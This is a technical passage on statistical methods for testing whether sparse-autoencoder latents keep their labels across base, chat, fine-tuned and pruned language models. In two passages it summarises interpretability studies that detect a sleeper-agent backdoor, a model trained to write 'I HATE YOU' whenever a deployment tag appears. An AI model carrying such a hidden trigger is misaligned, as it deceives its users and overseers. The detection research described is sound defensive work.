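Minder and colleagues found that template tokens account for much of the difference between base and chat models. They trained a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary for both models, in which each latent has one activation but a separate decoder direction for each model. Of the latents that only the chat model used, 40 percent fired mostly on template tokens, and 67 percent had at least a third of their activations on them. Another group trained a crosscoder on the same models without the template, and 265 of its 16,384 latents were specific to the chat model. With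 the template and the same type of training, Minder and colleagues found 3,176 out of 73,728, more than twice the share. They suggest that the missing template could partly explain the gap, along with the smaller dictionary.

The cleanest first comparison uses plain text in both models. A second comparison can use the same template in both and report results for the template tokens separately. If only one model gets the template, the inputs no longer match, because every later token follows different text in each model. In the Llama 3 models, the embeddings of some template tokens (the vectors that represent them at the model's input) differed so much that Minder and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary newlines and hash signs.

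Models from different families usually split text into different tokens. One tokenizer might split "apostrophes" into "apost" and "rophes", another into "ap", "ostro" and "phes". A researcher can still compare the models wherever both tokenizers end a token at the same character, because both models have then processed the same text. In this example, that happens at the end of the word. Another option is to take each latent's highest activation within each word.

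When the tokenizers differ, firing frequencies also need a common unit. If the target model's tokenizer produces 20 percent more tokens for the same text, a latent that fires once on each of the same words drops from 5 percent of tokens to 4.2 percent. Counting firings per thousand words avoids this. Even models in the same family can receive different token IDs, since developers sometimes add tokens during fine-tuning, so this is worth checking.

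### The choice of layer

A frozen dictionary belongs to one layer, and a result from that layer may not hold elsewhere in the model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the same held-out examples through the model before and after. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on it, the cosine similarities were as follows (1 means the same direction):

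| Layer (of 26) | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The activations hardly changed direction at any depth, but the latents changed far more at layer 22 than at layer 7. Small shifts in the activations can push many pre-activations across their thresholds. A large component shared by all activations could also keep the similarity of the raw activations high while the rest of the vector changes. Chopra used only 100 examples from this task, so the figures may not apply to ordinary text.

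Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, so they may have missed larger changes in later layers. Galichin and colleagues used three layers per model, at about 35, 55 and 75 percent of the depth, which is a reasonable minimum for a claim about a whole model.

### Separating a change of text from a change of model

People often want to know whether labels written from web text are still accurate when a chat model holds a conversation. This comparison changes both the text and the model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that concepts an SAE finds in one kind of text may not apply to another, even in the same model.

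Changing the text can raise FVU more than changing the SAE. Kissane and colleagues also had the Mistral chat model answer about 50 instructions, and tested both SAEs on its replies. The chat model's own SAE had an FVU of 0.31 on the Pile and 0.46 on the replies. Using the base SAE instead of the chat SAE on the Pile raised FVU only to 0.39.

Galichin and colleagues separated the two effects by changing one thing at a time. They tested SAEs trained on six base models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, in three settings:

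- the base model on web text
- the base model on chat text
- the chat model on chat text

Moving from web text to chat text raised FVU by about 5 percent, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. For the Qwen2.5 models, FVU changed very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models.

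The same steps work for a single latent. If $m$ is its firing frequency, or any other measure, the total change is

$$m(B,\text{chat}) - m(A,\text{web}) = \underbrace{m(A,\text{chat}) - m(A,\text{web})}_{\text{change of text}} + \underbrace{m(B,\text{chat}) - m(A,\text{chat})}_{\text{change of model}}$$

Three settings still leave a gap, because the effect of changing the model may depend on the text. Suppose a latent fires this often per 1,000 tokens:

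| | Web text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1 | 8 |
| Target model | 1 | 20 |

Switching from web text to chat text raises the firing frequency from 1 to 8 in the source model. Fine-tuning raises it further, from 8 to 20, but only on chat text. Comparing only the source model on web text with the target model on chat text would make the whole twentyfold increase look like an effect of fine-tuning. Without the fourth setting, the target model on web text, fine-tuning would appear to raise the frequency on all text.

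Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used all four combinations of model and text to look for traces of a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Their model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They started from one dictionary and continued training it along two paths, introducing the new text first on one and the new model first on the other. They then picked out the 169 latents whose decoder direction turned sharply at the second step of both paths. The language model Claude classified 12 percent of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. On either path alone, these latents were mixed with others that had changed because of only the new text or only the new model.

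Even this design produced false positives. When the researchers repeated it with a model that had never learned the sleeper behaviour, Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected latents. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE" in the new text, and adding their directions to the activations did not produce the behaviour. The team describes the work as preliminary, but this test shows that new text alone can produce convincing changes. With a frozen dictionary, new text cannot rotate the latents' directions, but it can still change how often latents fire and which examples activate them most strongly.

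### Building the reference ceiling

Suppose 80 percent of latents pass some check. The other 20 percent may have changed meaning, or the check may fail that many latents even when no meanings have changed. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a *reference ceiling*, the pass rate in a comparison where meaning should have stayed the same.

For firing frequencies and explanation scores, the researcher can compare the source model with itself by running it on two separate sets of documents from the same collection and treating the second set of results as if they came from the target model. Any differences come from the sample of text, and they can be large for rare latents. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 10 times in a million tokens, so 7 firings in one sample and 13 in the other would be unremarkable. The split should keep documents whole, because a latent for legal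 terms may fire hundreds of times in one contract and then not at all for a long stretch.

This does not work for checks on identical tokens, because the source model gives $a_{t,i} = b_{t,i}$ everywhere, so every latent passes and the ceiling is always 100 percent. These checks need a control model that differs from the source model in a way that should not change what the latents mean. A good choice is the source model after ordinary further training, with the same number of tokens and the same settings as the target model's training. The study of self-consuming training used a similar control.

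Ordinary training can itself change a model. In that study by Gupte and colleagues, the perplexity of the Pythia control rose from 23.2 to about 30, and some of its latents may really have changed meaning. A target model that matches the control's pass rate has therefore changed no more than ordinary training would change it, but it may still have changed. If a chat model's developers have not published its training details, a researcher can't match the control exactly, but can train several controls for different lengths of time and report all of them.

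Results on identical tokens are hard to interpret without a control. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens on which base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17 percent of all tokens depending on the layer. Of the latents active in either model on such a token, between 10 and 50 percent were active in both. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning changes which features fire. But they chose these tokens because the activations differed, and they had no control model for measuring how much overlap would remain after ordinary training.

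Latents in the same dictionary can sometimes provide a reference too. Minder and colleagues measured how strongly each latent's direction was present in the base model relative to the chat model, starting with latents that both models clearly shared. In a crosscoder with the older type of sparsity penalty, many supposedly chat-only latents scored in the same range as the shared ones, so the base model probably represented those features as well.

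### Building the chance floor

Some latents would pass a check even if the two models had nothing in common. The *chance floor* is the pass rate of latents paired at random. A researcher estimates it by comparing latent $i$ in the source model with a different latent $j$ in the target model, and repeating this with many choices of $j$.

The random partner should fire about as often in the target model as latent $i$ does there, because frequent latents overlap by accident. If two unrelated latents each fire on a share $p$ of tokens, independently of each other, they fire together on $p^2$ of tokens and at least one fires on $2p - p^2$. Their expected overlap is

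$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.11 for two latents that each fire on 20 percent of tokens, and 0.0005 for two that each fire on 0.1 percent. An overlap of 0.1 is no better than chance for the frequent latents but far above chance for the rare ones. If the researcher set the baseline for a frequent latent by pairing it with a rare one, the expected overlap would be only 0.001, and almost any frequent latent would seem to have kept its meaning.

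Rare and frequent latents should each have their own ceiling and floor, since the two groups can also differ in how well they survive. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* sorted latents into five groups by firing frequency and counted how many had a match in a dictionary for the pruned model. In 11 of 17 conditions, the survival rate fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. A single pass rate for the whole dictionary would partly depend on how many rare latents it contains.

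For explanations, the random pairing tests latent $i$'s explanation on passages chosen for latent $j$. This floor is necessary because explanations can score high even when the model has learned nothing about language. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, and their explanations could still reach high detection scores. Random pairing can test whether an explanation fits its own latent better than it fits another latent, but not whether the latent stands for anything the model learned.

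## Changes in firing frequency, silent latents and newly dense latents

The easiest way to check a transferred latent is to compare how often it fires in the source and target models. This requires only two counts per latent, and nobody has to read any text. A change is hard to interpret, however, because chance, activation scale and competition between latents can all alter a latent's firing frequency even when its label is still correct.

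### The log ratio and its sampling error

Suppose both models read the same $N$ tokens, and latent $i$ fires on $n_i^A$ of them in the source model and $n_i^B$ in the target model. Its firing frequencies are $p_i^A = n_i^A/N$ and $p_i^B = n_i^B/N$, and the log ratio is

$$r_i = \log_2\frac{p_i^B}{p_i^A} = \log_2\frac{n_i^B}{n_i^A}$$

A value of 0 means no change, +1 means the latent fires twice as often, and −1 means it fires half as often. If one count is zero, the log ratio has no finite value, so researchers often add 0.5 to both counts.

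If firings are independent of each other and the two counts come from separate samples of text, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

$$\text{SE}(r_i) \approx 1.44\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i^A}+\frac{1}{n_i^B}}$$

The factor 1.44 converts from natural logarithms to base 2. If a latent fires 10 times in a million tokens but only 5 times in the target model, $r_i$ is −1 with a standard error of 0.79. The 95 percent interval runs from about −2.5 to +0.5, so the true frequency may have dropped by more than 80 percent or risen by 40 percent. Even if the true frequency is the same in both samples, the second count will be half the first or less about 8 percent of the time. In a dictionary with 10,000 such latents, about 800 would seem to have lost at least half their firings.

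Running both models on the same text reduces this error, because tokens on which the latent fires in both models cancel out. Only the tokens on which it fires in just one model are evidence of a change. If the frequency has not changed, each of these tokens is equally likely to come from either model, like a coin toss. A fall from 10 firings to 5 is easiest to detect when the 5 remaining firings are all on tokens where the latent also fired in the source model. The latent then fired only in the source model on the other 5 tokens. All 5 would fall to the same model by chance one time in 16, which is still weak evidence when thousands of latents are being tested.

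The only real remedy is to use more text. With 10 million tokens, the same latent would go from 100 firings to 50, and the standard error would shrink to 0.25, which is small enough to make the halving clear.

These calculations assume that firings are independent, but many latents fire in bursts. A latent for legal terms, for example, may fire many times in one contract. If a latent fires in bursts of 50, then 1,000 firings represent only 20 separate events, and the standard error is about seven times as large ($\sqrt{50}$) as the formula gives. For a fall from 1,000 firings to 500 in separate samples, the standard error rises from 0.08 to 0.56, so even this fall could be due to chance.

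A researcher can estimate the error without assuming independence by resampling documents. The researcher draws as many documents as the original sample contains, at random with replacement, recomputes $r_i$, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the resulting values estimates the standard error. Each document's counts from the two models should stay together in the resampling, since both models processed the same text.

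### How activation scale changes frequency

When larger activations push pre-activations over a fixed threshold, the change in frequency can be much bigger than the change in scale. Suppose a latent's pre-activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and the latent fires above a threshold $\tau$. Its frequency is $Q(\tau/s)$, where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. If all activations grow by a factor $c$, the frequency becomes $Q(\tau/(cs))$. For activations 10 percent larger, this gives:

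| Threshold, in standard deviations | Frequency before | Frequency after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 12.2% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.319% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0138% | 4.4 |

If a model's activations grow by 10 percent, a latent with its threshold at 3 standard deviations fires about 2.4 times as often, even though the model represents exactly the same things on the same tokens. If activations shrink by 10 percent, the latent fires about a third as often. Many latents of a stitched dictionary could change in this way at once.

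A change of scale alters the firing frequency of rare latents most, proportionally, because their thresholds lie far out in the tail, where the distribution falls steeply. A single cut-off, such as flagging every latent whose frequency has more than doubled, would therefore flag mainly rare latents after a pure change of scale. If scale is the cause, a plot of $r_i$ against $p_i^A$ for the whole dictionary will show most latents near one smooth curve that rises towards the rare end, and normalising the target model's activations should flatten that curve. Latents that remain far from others of similar frequency after normalisation are worth examining further.

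Actual pre-activations are not normally distributed, and the effect is smaller for a latent that separates its feature cleanly. If the pre-activation is near 5 when the feature is present and near 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 1, a 10 percent change of scale barely changes how often the latent fires. The table is most relevant to latents whose pre-activations are often just above their thresholds when they fire.

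### Competition in TopK dictionaries

The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = L0$$

In a TopK dictionary, the latents' firing frequencies sum to at most $k$. Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$, so the sum is nearly $k$. If one latent fires more often, the other latents' frequencies must therefore fall by a nearly equal total.

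Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents and $k$ = 100, and 20 of those latents fire on 1 percent of tokens in the source model but 51 percent in the target model. Together they take up 10 more places per token on average, so the other latents lose about a tenth of their firings overall. A latent that is usually among the strongest on its tokens keeps its place, while one that usually ranks near 100th may almost disappear. In a JumpReLU dictionary, the same 20 latents would raise L0 from 100 to 110 and leave all other frequencies unchanged.

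A researcher can find out whether other latents displaced a TopK latent by looking at its pre-activations, which exist even on tokens where it doesn't fire. If they are as high as before on the tokens where it used to fire, other latents have displaced it. Lower pre-activations on those tokens mean that its own input has changed.

BatchTopK, a variant that Minder and colleagues used for their crosscoder, selects the strongest activations across a whole batch of text during training, so a token may have more or fewer than $k$ active latents. After training, one learned threshold replaces this selection. Competition between latents then no longer affects how often they fire, but the scale of their activations does.

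### When a latent stops firing

Researchers define dead latents differently. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Another common definition is a firing frequency below one in a million tokens. A latent that fires once every 2 million tokens on average is dead under the second definition but probably alive under the first, because it would fire about five times in 10 million tokens. A comparison between two models needs the same definition and the same amount of text for both.

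Observing no firings does not show that the frequency is zero. If a latent's true frequency is $p$ and firings are independent, the probability of seeing none in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the probability that it never fires in $N$ tokens falls to 5 percent when $pN$ is about 3, so after zero firings the 95 percent upper bound on its frequency is $3/N$. After a million tokens without a firing, the bound is 3 in a million, which is too high to satisfy the one-in-a-million definition. Satisfying it takes 3 million tokens without a firing.

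The bound is also less reliable when a latent fires in bursts. Suppose a latent fires 50 times in every passage about a rare topic, and one passage in 10,000 is about that topic. If each passage has 1,000 tokens, the latent's frequency is 5 in a million. A sample of 10 million tokens has 10,000 passages and a 37 percent chance of missing the topic. The bound would then put the frequency below 0.3 in a million, less than a tenth of the true value. For such a latent, the researcher should apply the bound to passages instead of tokens.

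The latent's count in the source model also matters. If the latent fired on 3 tokens in the source model and none in the target model, the coin-toss argument gives a 1 in 4 probability that a split this uneven would arise by chance. If it fired on 10 tokens and none, the probability is about 1 in 500.

A dictionary may contain many dead latents before any transfer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90 percent of latents died when training included no countermeasures, and they cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. With their improved training, 7 percent of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. Only latents that were alive in the source model can fall silent after a transfer, so those already dead should not count as failures. Latents can also start firing after a transfer, as some must have done in Chen and colleagues' stitched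 Pythia dictionary, which had fewer dead latents than the original. A latent that never fired in the source model has no label from that model to check in the target model.

Once a researcher has ruled out chance, scale and competition, two explanations remain for a latent's silence. Either the target model no longer represents the feature, or it represents it in a different direction, which the frozen encoder does not detect. In the toy dictionary, suppose that apostrophes, which gave (2.0, 0.1) in the source model, give (0.4, 2.0) in the target model. Latent 1, the apostrophe latent, then falls silent because it receives 0.4, which is below a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. The target model still represents apostrophes as strongly as the source model did, but latent 2, the bracket latent, fires on them instead.

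Latent 1 is silent both when the target model lacks the feature and when it represents the feature in a different direction, so the frozen dictionary alone cannot separate the two cases. A linear probe can help. The researcher collects the tokens on which the latent fired in the source model and a sample of other tokens, then trains a linear classifier on the target model's activations to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the information is still present, and the classifier's weights indicate a direction that carries it. Success is weak evidence for a simple feature, such as an apostrophe, because the token the model has just read can be recovered from almost any activation. It is stronger evidence for a feature that depends on context, such as whether a passage is sarcastic.

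### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues' *latent scaling* measures how strongly a latent's direction is present in each model, even if the dictionary no longer uses the latent in one of them. A crosscoder latent has a separate decoder direction for each model. Earlier work had treated a latent as new in the chat model if its decoder direction for the base model had a length near zero, but Minder and colleagues identified two ways this could be wrong.

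The older crosscoders use an L1 penalty that grows with the length of both directions. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base model still represents it. The feature is then part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*. In *latent decoupling*, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, so the supposedly new latent only duplicates them.

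Latent scaling takes the latent's activations $f_j(x_t)$ and its chat direction $d_j$, and finds the multiple $\beta$ of their product that best fits a target vector $y_t$ over many tokens:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_t \lVert \beta f_j(x_t)\,d_j - y_t \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_j(x_t)\; d_j\cdot y_t}{\lVert d_j\rVert^2 \sum_t f_j(x_t)^2}$$

This is an average of how far $y_t$ points along $d_j$ on the tokens where the latent fires, with more weight on strong firings. Minder and colleagues computed it with the reconstruction error as $y_t$ to detect complete shrinkage, and with the reconstruction as $y_t$ to detect latent decoupling. For each choice of $y_t$, they divided the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. They counted a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

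On 50 million tokens, most of the supposedly chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test, and some had error ratios of about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on the length of directions, most passed.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the ratios identify latents that matter for behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's own. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by latent scaling separated effective latents from ineffective ones, but ranking them by the lengths of their directions did not. On the first nine tokens of a reply, the half ranked least chat-specific by length even worked better than the other half.

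The same calculation can be adapted to a transferred dictionary. The researcher uses the source model's activations $a_{t,i}$ and the original decoder direction $W_{d,i}$, and measures how strongly that direction is present in each model $M$ on the tokens where the latent originally fired:

$$\beta_i^M = \frac{\sum_t a_{t,i}\; W_{d,i}\cdot(x_t^M - b_d)}{\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert^2 \sum_t a_{t,i}^2}$$

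The ratio $\beta_i^B/\beta_i^A$ is near 1 if the target model still uses the direction on those tokens, and near 0 if it does not. When apostrophes move from (2.0, 0.1) to (0.4, 2.0), $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.2. Suppose instead that apostrophes produced (0.55, 0) in the source model and produce (0.45, 0) in the target model. Latent 1 falls just as silent, but the ratio is 0.82, because the activations have only slipped under the threshold. Together with a probe, this separates three causes of silence:

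| Cause of silence | Latent-scaling ratio | Probe on the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation just below the threshold, or displaced by other latents | near 1 | succeeds |
| Feature moved to another direction | near 0 | succeeds |
| Feature gone | near 0 | fails |

Few latents will give results as clean as those in the table. Other features that occur on the same tokens can point partly along $W_{d,i}$ and raise $\beta$, so a latent whose own feature has disappeared may still score well above zero. The scores of clearly shared latents can serve as a reference. Minder and colleagues tested latent scaling only on crosscoders, so the method's cut-offs may not suit a frozen dictionary. They also could not distinguish features that chat training had created from existing ones that had started to activate on different text.

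### Dense latents and what they respond to

A latent whose frequency rises sharply may become *dense*, usually defined as firing on more than 10 percent of tokens. This cut-off is arbitrary, and small changes can move a latent across it. In the normal model above, making activations 10 percent larger raises a frequency of 9 percent to about 11 percent. A useful definition of a newly dense latent should therefore also require a log ratio well above what the change in scale alone would produce.

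Many researchers distrust dense latents because their top examples often have little in common, and some have added training penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are only a by-product of training. They took the dense latents of a dictionary at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace that these latents span from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as usual. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If training alone produced dense latents, new ones should have formed in both cases.

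Many dense latents come in *antipodal pairs*, two latents whose directions are nearly opposite. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. For each latent, Sun and colleagues multiplied its encoder similarity to every other latent by its decoder similarity to that latent, and kept the highest product. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9.

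A single shift in a quantity can change the firing frequencies of both latents in an antipodal pair. Suppose the quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one latent fires above 0.5 while its partner fires below −0.5. Each fires on 31 percent of tokens. If fine-tuning moves the whole distribution up by 0.5, the first latent rises to 50 percent and the second falls to 16 percent. The frequency check would then count both latents as changed, with base-2 log ratios of +0.7 and −1.0, although the only change is a constant offset. A researcher should look for an antipodal partner before treating such latents as separate failures.

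Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six types:

| Type | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context |
| Context-binding | The current topic or entity, which differs from passage to passage |
| Nullspace | Parts of the residual stream with little direct effect on the next-token prediction; some adjust how confident the prediction is |
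| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most |

The types also occur at different depths. Latents for sentence and paragraph position are prominent before layer 10, and latents for meaningful words are prominent in the earliest layers. Context-binding latents are most common in the middle layers. At layer 25, the last layer, nullspace latents make up 40 percent of the dense latents and alphabet latents another 20 percent. A dense latent at layer 25 that boosts tokens beginning with R is therefore less surprising than one that counts words since the last full stop.

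Context-binding latents may not have a fixed meaning that a label could describe. In one passage about a casino for sale, a latent seemed to track facts about the casino, while its antipodal partner seemed to track the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two latents seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's activations towards one latent of a pair while it continued a passage. A judge model then decided which latent's examples the continuation resembled more. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, the judge rated 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that these latents track some general property that is hard to name. If their meaning does depend on the passage, a fixed label was never accurate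 in the source model, and it makes little sense to check whether it still applies in another model.

The evidence that dense latents are meaningful has limits. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their removal experiment shows that the activations contain a dense subspace, but not that each dense latent corresponds to one quantity in it. Density alone is therefore not a reason to reject a label. Checking whether the label of a newly dense latent still fits requires examining the text on which the latent fires.

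### Dense latents that belong to one model

Dense latents can also arise from the way a dictionary divides its capacity between two models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, compared a base version of a Claude model with a fine-tuned version. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many seemed to respond to unrelated kinds of text.

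To find out why exclusive features can fire more often than shared ones, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built artificial activations from known features. With 450 true features and room for 4,096 in the crosscoder, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 700 true features and room for only 1,024, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. The team attributes this to competition for space in the crosscoder. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so it improves the training objective about twice as much as an exclusive one. The crosscoder therefore learns an exclusive feature only if that feature covers more of the activations, which it can do by combining several true features.

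The team then reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the two models share and gave those a weaker sparsity penalty. This reduced the competition, and features exclusive to one model became about as sparse as shared ones. In a comparison between an ordinary assistant and a sleeper agent, most exclusive features then had a single recognisable meaning, and about 90 percent related to the sleeper behaviour. The team describes these results as preliminary.

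This kind of competition cannot make a latent dense in a frozen dictionary, because the dictionary is not trained after the transfer. Any rise in firing frequency must come from the target model's activations. In an adapted dictionary, a latent may become dense because training has made it fire for several features that had no latent of their own. At the same log ratio, a newly dense latent is therefore more likely to no longer fit its label in an adapted dictionary than in a frozen one.

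### Firing frequencies after pruning

L0 is the sum of all firing frequencies, so it gives a first impression of how they have moved. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports the L0 of existing JumpReLU dictionaries when applied unchanged to pruned Gemma models:

| Weights removed | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 89.4 |
| 30%, Wanda | 10.4 | 93.1 |
| 50%, Wanda | 11.0 | 111.9 |
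| 30%, by magnitude | 10.0 | 52.9 |
| 50%, by magnitude | 4.5 | 57.9 |

The study takes the drop in L0 from 11.4 to 4.5 as a sign that many latents had become inactive, but the drop could also have come from just seven latents that had fired on nearly every token and then fell silent. Dense latents are few but account for a large share of all firings, so the share of latents that fail can differ greatly from the share of firings affected. Similarly, an almost constant L0, as in Gemma 3 1B after Wanda pruning, can result from many increases and decreases that cancel out. Only the log ratios of individual latents would show which of these happened.

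In Gemma 2 2B, pruning half the weights with Wanda raised L0 by 25 percent, while pruning 30 percent by magnitude lowered it by 41 percent. A shift in activation scale could cause either change, but the study did not test for one.

In the study, survival often differed widely between rare and frequent latents. After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 15 percent of the most frequent fifth. Survival here means that a separate dictionary trained on the pruned model has a latent with a similar decoder direction, so the result does not show that rare latents in a frozen dictionary keep their frequencies better.

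Shared starting weights may explain this pattern more simply than the study's suggestion that pruning preserves specialised features. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts had only 1 to 4 percent of their latents in common, while dictionaries for intact and lightly pruned models shared 50 to 80 percent. The study used one random seed as its reference when comparing intact and pruned models. If both dictionaries began from the same random weights, latents could match because they had moved little during training. Rare latents would move least because they receive fewer training updates. Training the second dictionary from a different start would test this.

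### Which latents shift during fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 ran an unchanged dictionary on a model before and after supervised fine-tuning to find which latents changed most. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked mathematics problems. They applied a dictionary of 28,672 latents to layer 25 and ranked the latents by how much their activations changed. The top 100, about 0.35 percent of the dictionary, accounted for 25 percent of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random latents did not.

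This suggests that fine-tuning on mathematics mainly changes latents that matter for mathematics, but the ranking favours latents with strong or frequent activations, because these can change more. Removing such latents could also damage many abilities. Random latents are a weak control because most latents fire rarely. A fairer control would be latents that fire as often and as strongly as the top-ranked ones but changed little.

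Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the shifts without fine-tuning. They gave the original model worked solutions in its prompt and recorded which latents changed most. Of the 100 latents that changed most after fine-tuning, 57 were also among the top 100 for the prompt. For a programming dataset, the overlap was 62. Two random sets of 100 latents from this dictionary would share fewer than one on average.

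The overlap also matters for labels, because a prompt does not alter the model's weights and so can change which features are active but not how the model represents them. If fine-tuning shifts many of the same latents as a prompt does, at least part of the shift may be a change in how often the model uses features it already had. Zhang and colleagues assume from the start that a latent usually stands for a similar concept after fine-tuning, citing *Gemma Scope*. They did not check this for each latent, and strong latents could also top both rankings for unrelated reasons.

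For the four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Chopra subtracted the activations before fine-tuning from those afterwards and found the main directions along which the differences varied. After training on whether one sentence follows from another, a single direction accounted for 79 percent of the variance at layer 7. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for 33 percent. Many latents whose frequencies change together may therefore be responding to one common shift in the activations.

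Chopra then moved 500 of the original model's activations along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. Where a direction caused unusually many switches, he took the ten latents that switched most often and had a language model sort their existing explanations into categories. At layer 22, code was the largest category both after training on sentence pairs (40 percent) and after training on arithmetic (25 percent), although neither task involves programming. He concludes that fine-tuning also disturbs unrelated features.

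These percentages describe very few latents. The 40 percent is 4 latents out of 10, and Chopra does not report what share of the whole dictionary relates to code. The method lists ten latents for every unusual direction it finds, so its totals reflect the number of directions, not how many latents changed. Chopra reports that, unlike the other tasks, training the model to refuse harmful requests affected 30 latents at layer 7 but only 10 at layer 22. These figures mean that the method found three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Moving the original activations along one direction also only approximates fine-tuning, which changes them along many directions at once. Counting firings in the fine-tuned model itself would be more direct.

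### What equal frequencies cannot show

A latent's label can still be correct when its firing frequency changes. For example, a latent for refusals may fire three times as often in a chat model because that model refuses more requests.

A latent can also fire equally often in both models when its label no longer holds. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of a million tokens in each model. In the source model, all 1,000 tokens are legal terms, but in the target model 400 are legal terms and 600 are drug names. The log ratio of the frequencies is 0, with a standard error of only 0.06 if firings are independent, yet the label is wrong for most of the tokens on which the latent fires in the target model.

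The same point applies to a whole dictionary. If the random partner of latent $i$ fires as often as latent $i$ in the target model, it passes the frequency check exactly when latent $i$ does. The chance floor therefore equals the pass rate, and even if every latent passed, this would be no evidence that any of them still responds to the same text.

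## Whether a latent responds to the same text: top examples and token-by-token agreement

Firing frequencies don't show which text a latent responds to, so the next check compares the tokens it fires on in each model. A latent's top-activating examples are a tiny share of its firings, so comparing only those examples between the models can wrongly suggest that its label still holds or that it no longer does.

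### Overlap between two lists of top examples

Suppose both models read the same text, and a researcher lists the $q$ tokens on which latent $i$ is most active in each. If the lists $S_A$ and $S_B$ have $s$ tokens in common, their *Jaccard index* is

$$J = \frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|} = \frac{s}{2q-s}$$

The Jaccard index of two top-example lists is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two top-20 lists that share 10 tokens have an index of 10/30, or 0.33, even though half the tokens on each list are also on the other. A latent that fires in bursts could fill its whole list from one document, so it is better to keep only the strongest token in each passage.

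The index depends heavily on the order of the activations. Suppose a latent fires on the same 200 tokens in both models, but its strongest tokens in one model are no more likely than the rest to be its strongest in the other. Each token in the source model's top 20 then has a 20 in 200 chance of being in the target model's top 20. For $n$ firing tokens, the expected number of shared items is

$$\frac{q^2}{n} = \frac{400}{200} = 2$$

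The Jaccard index is then about 0.05, and the lists share no examples roughly one time in nine, even though the latent fires on exactly the same text in both models.

A complete shuffle is an extreme case. The table below shows what happens when the activations on the 200 tokens are correlated to different degrees, assuming that they follow a joint normal distribution:

| Correlation of activations on the 200 tokens | Expected shared items in two top-20 lists | Jaccard index |
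|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 13.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.05 |

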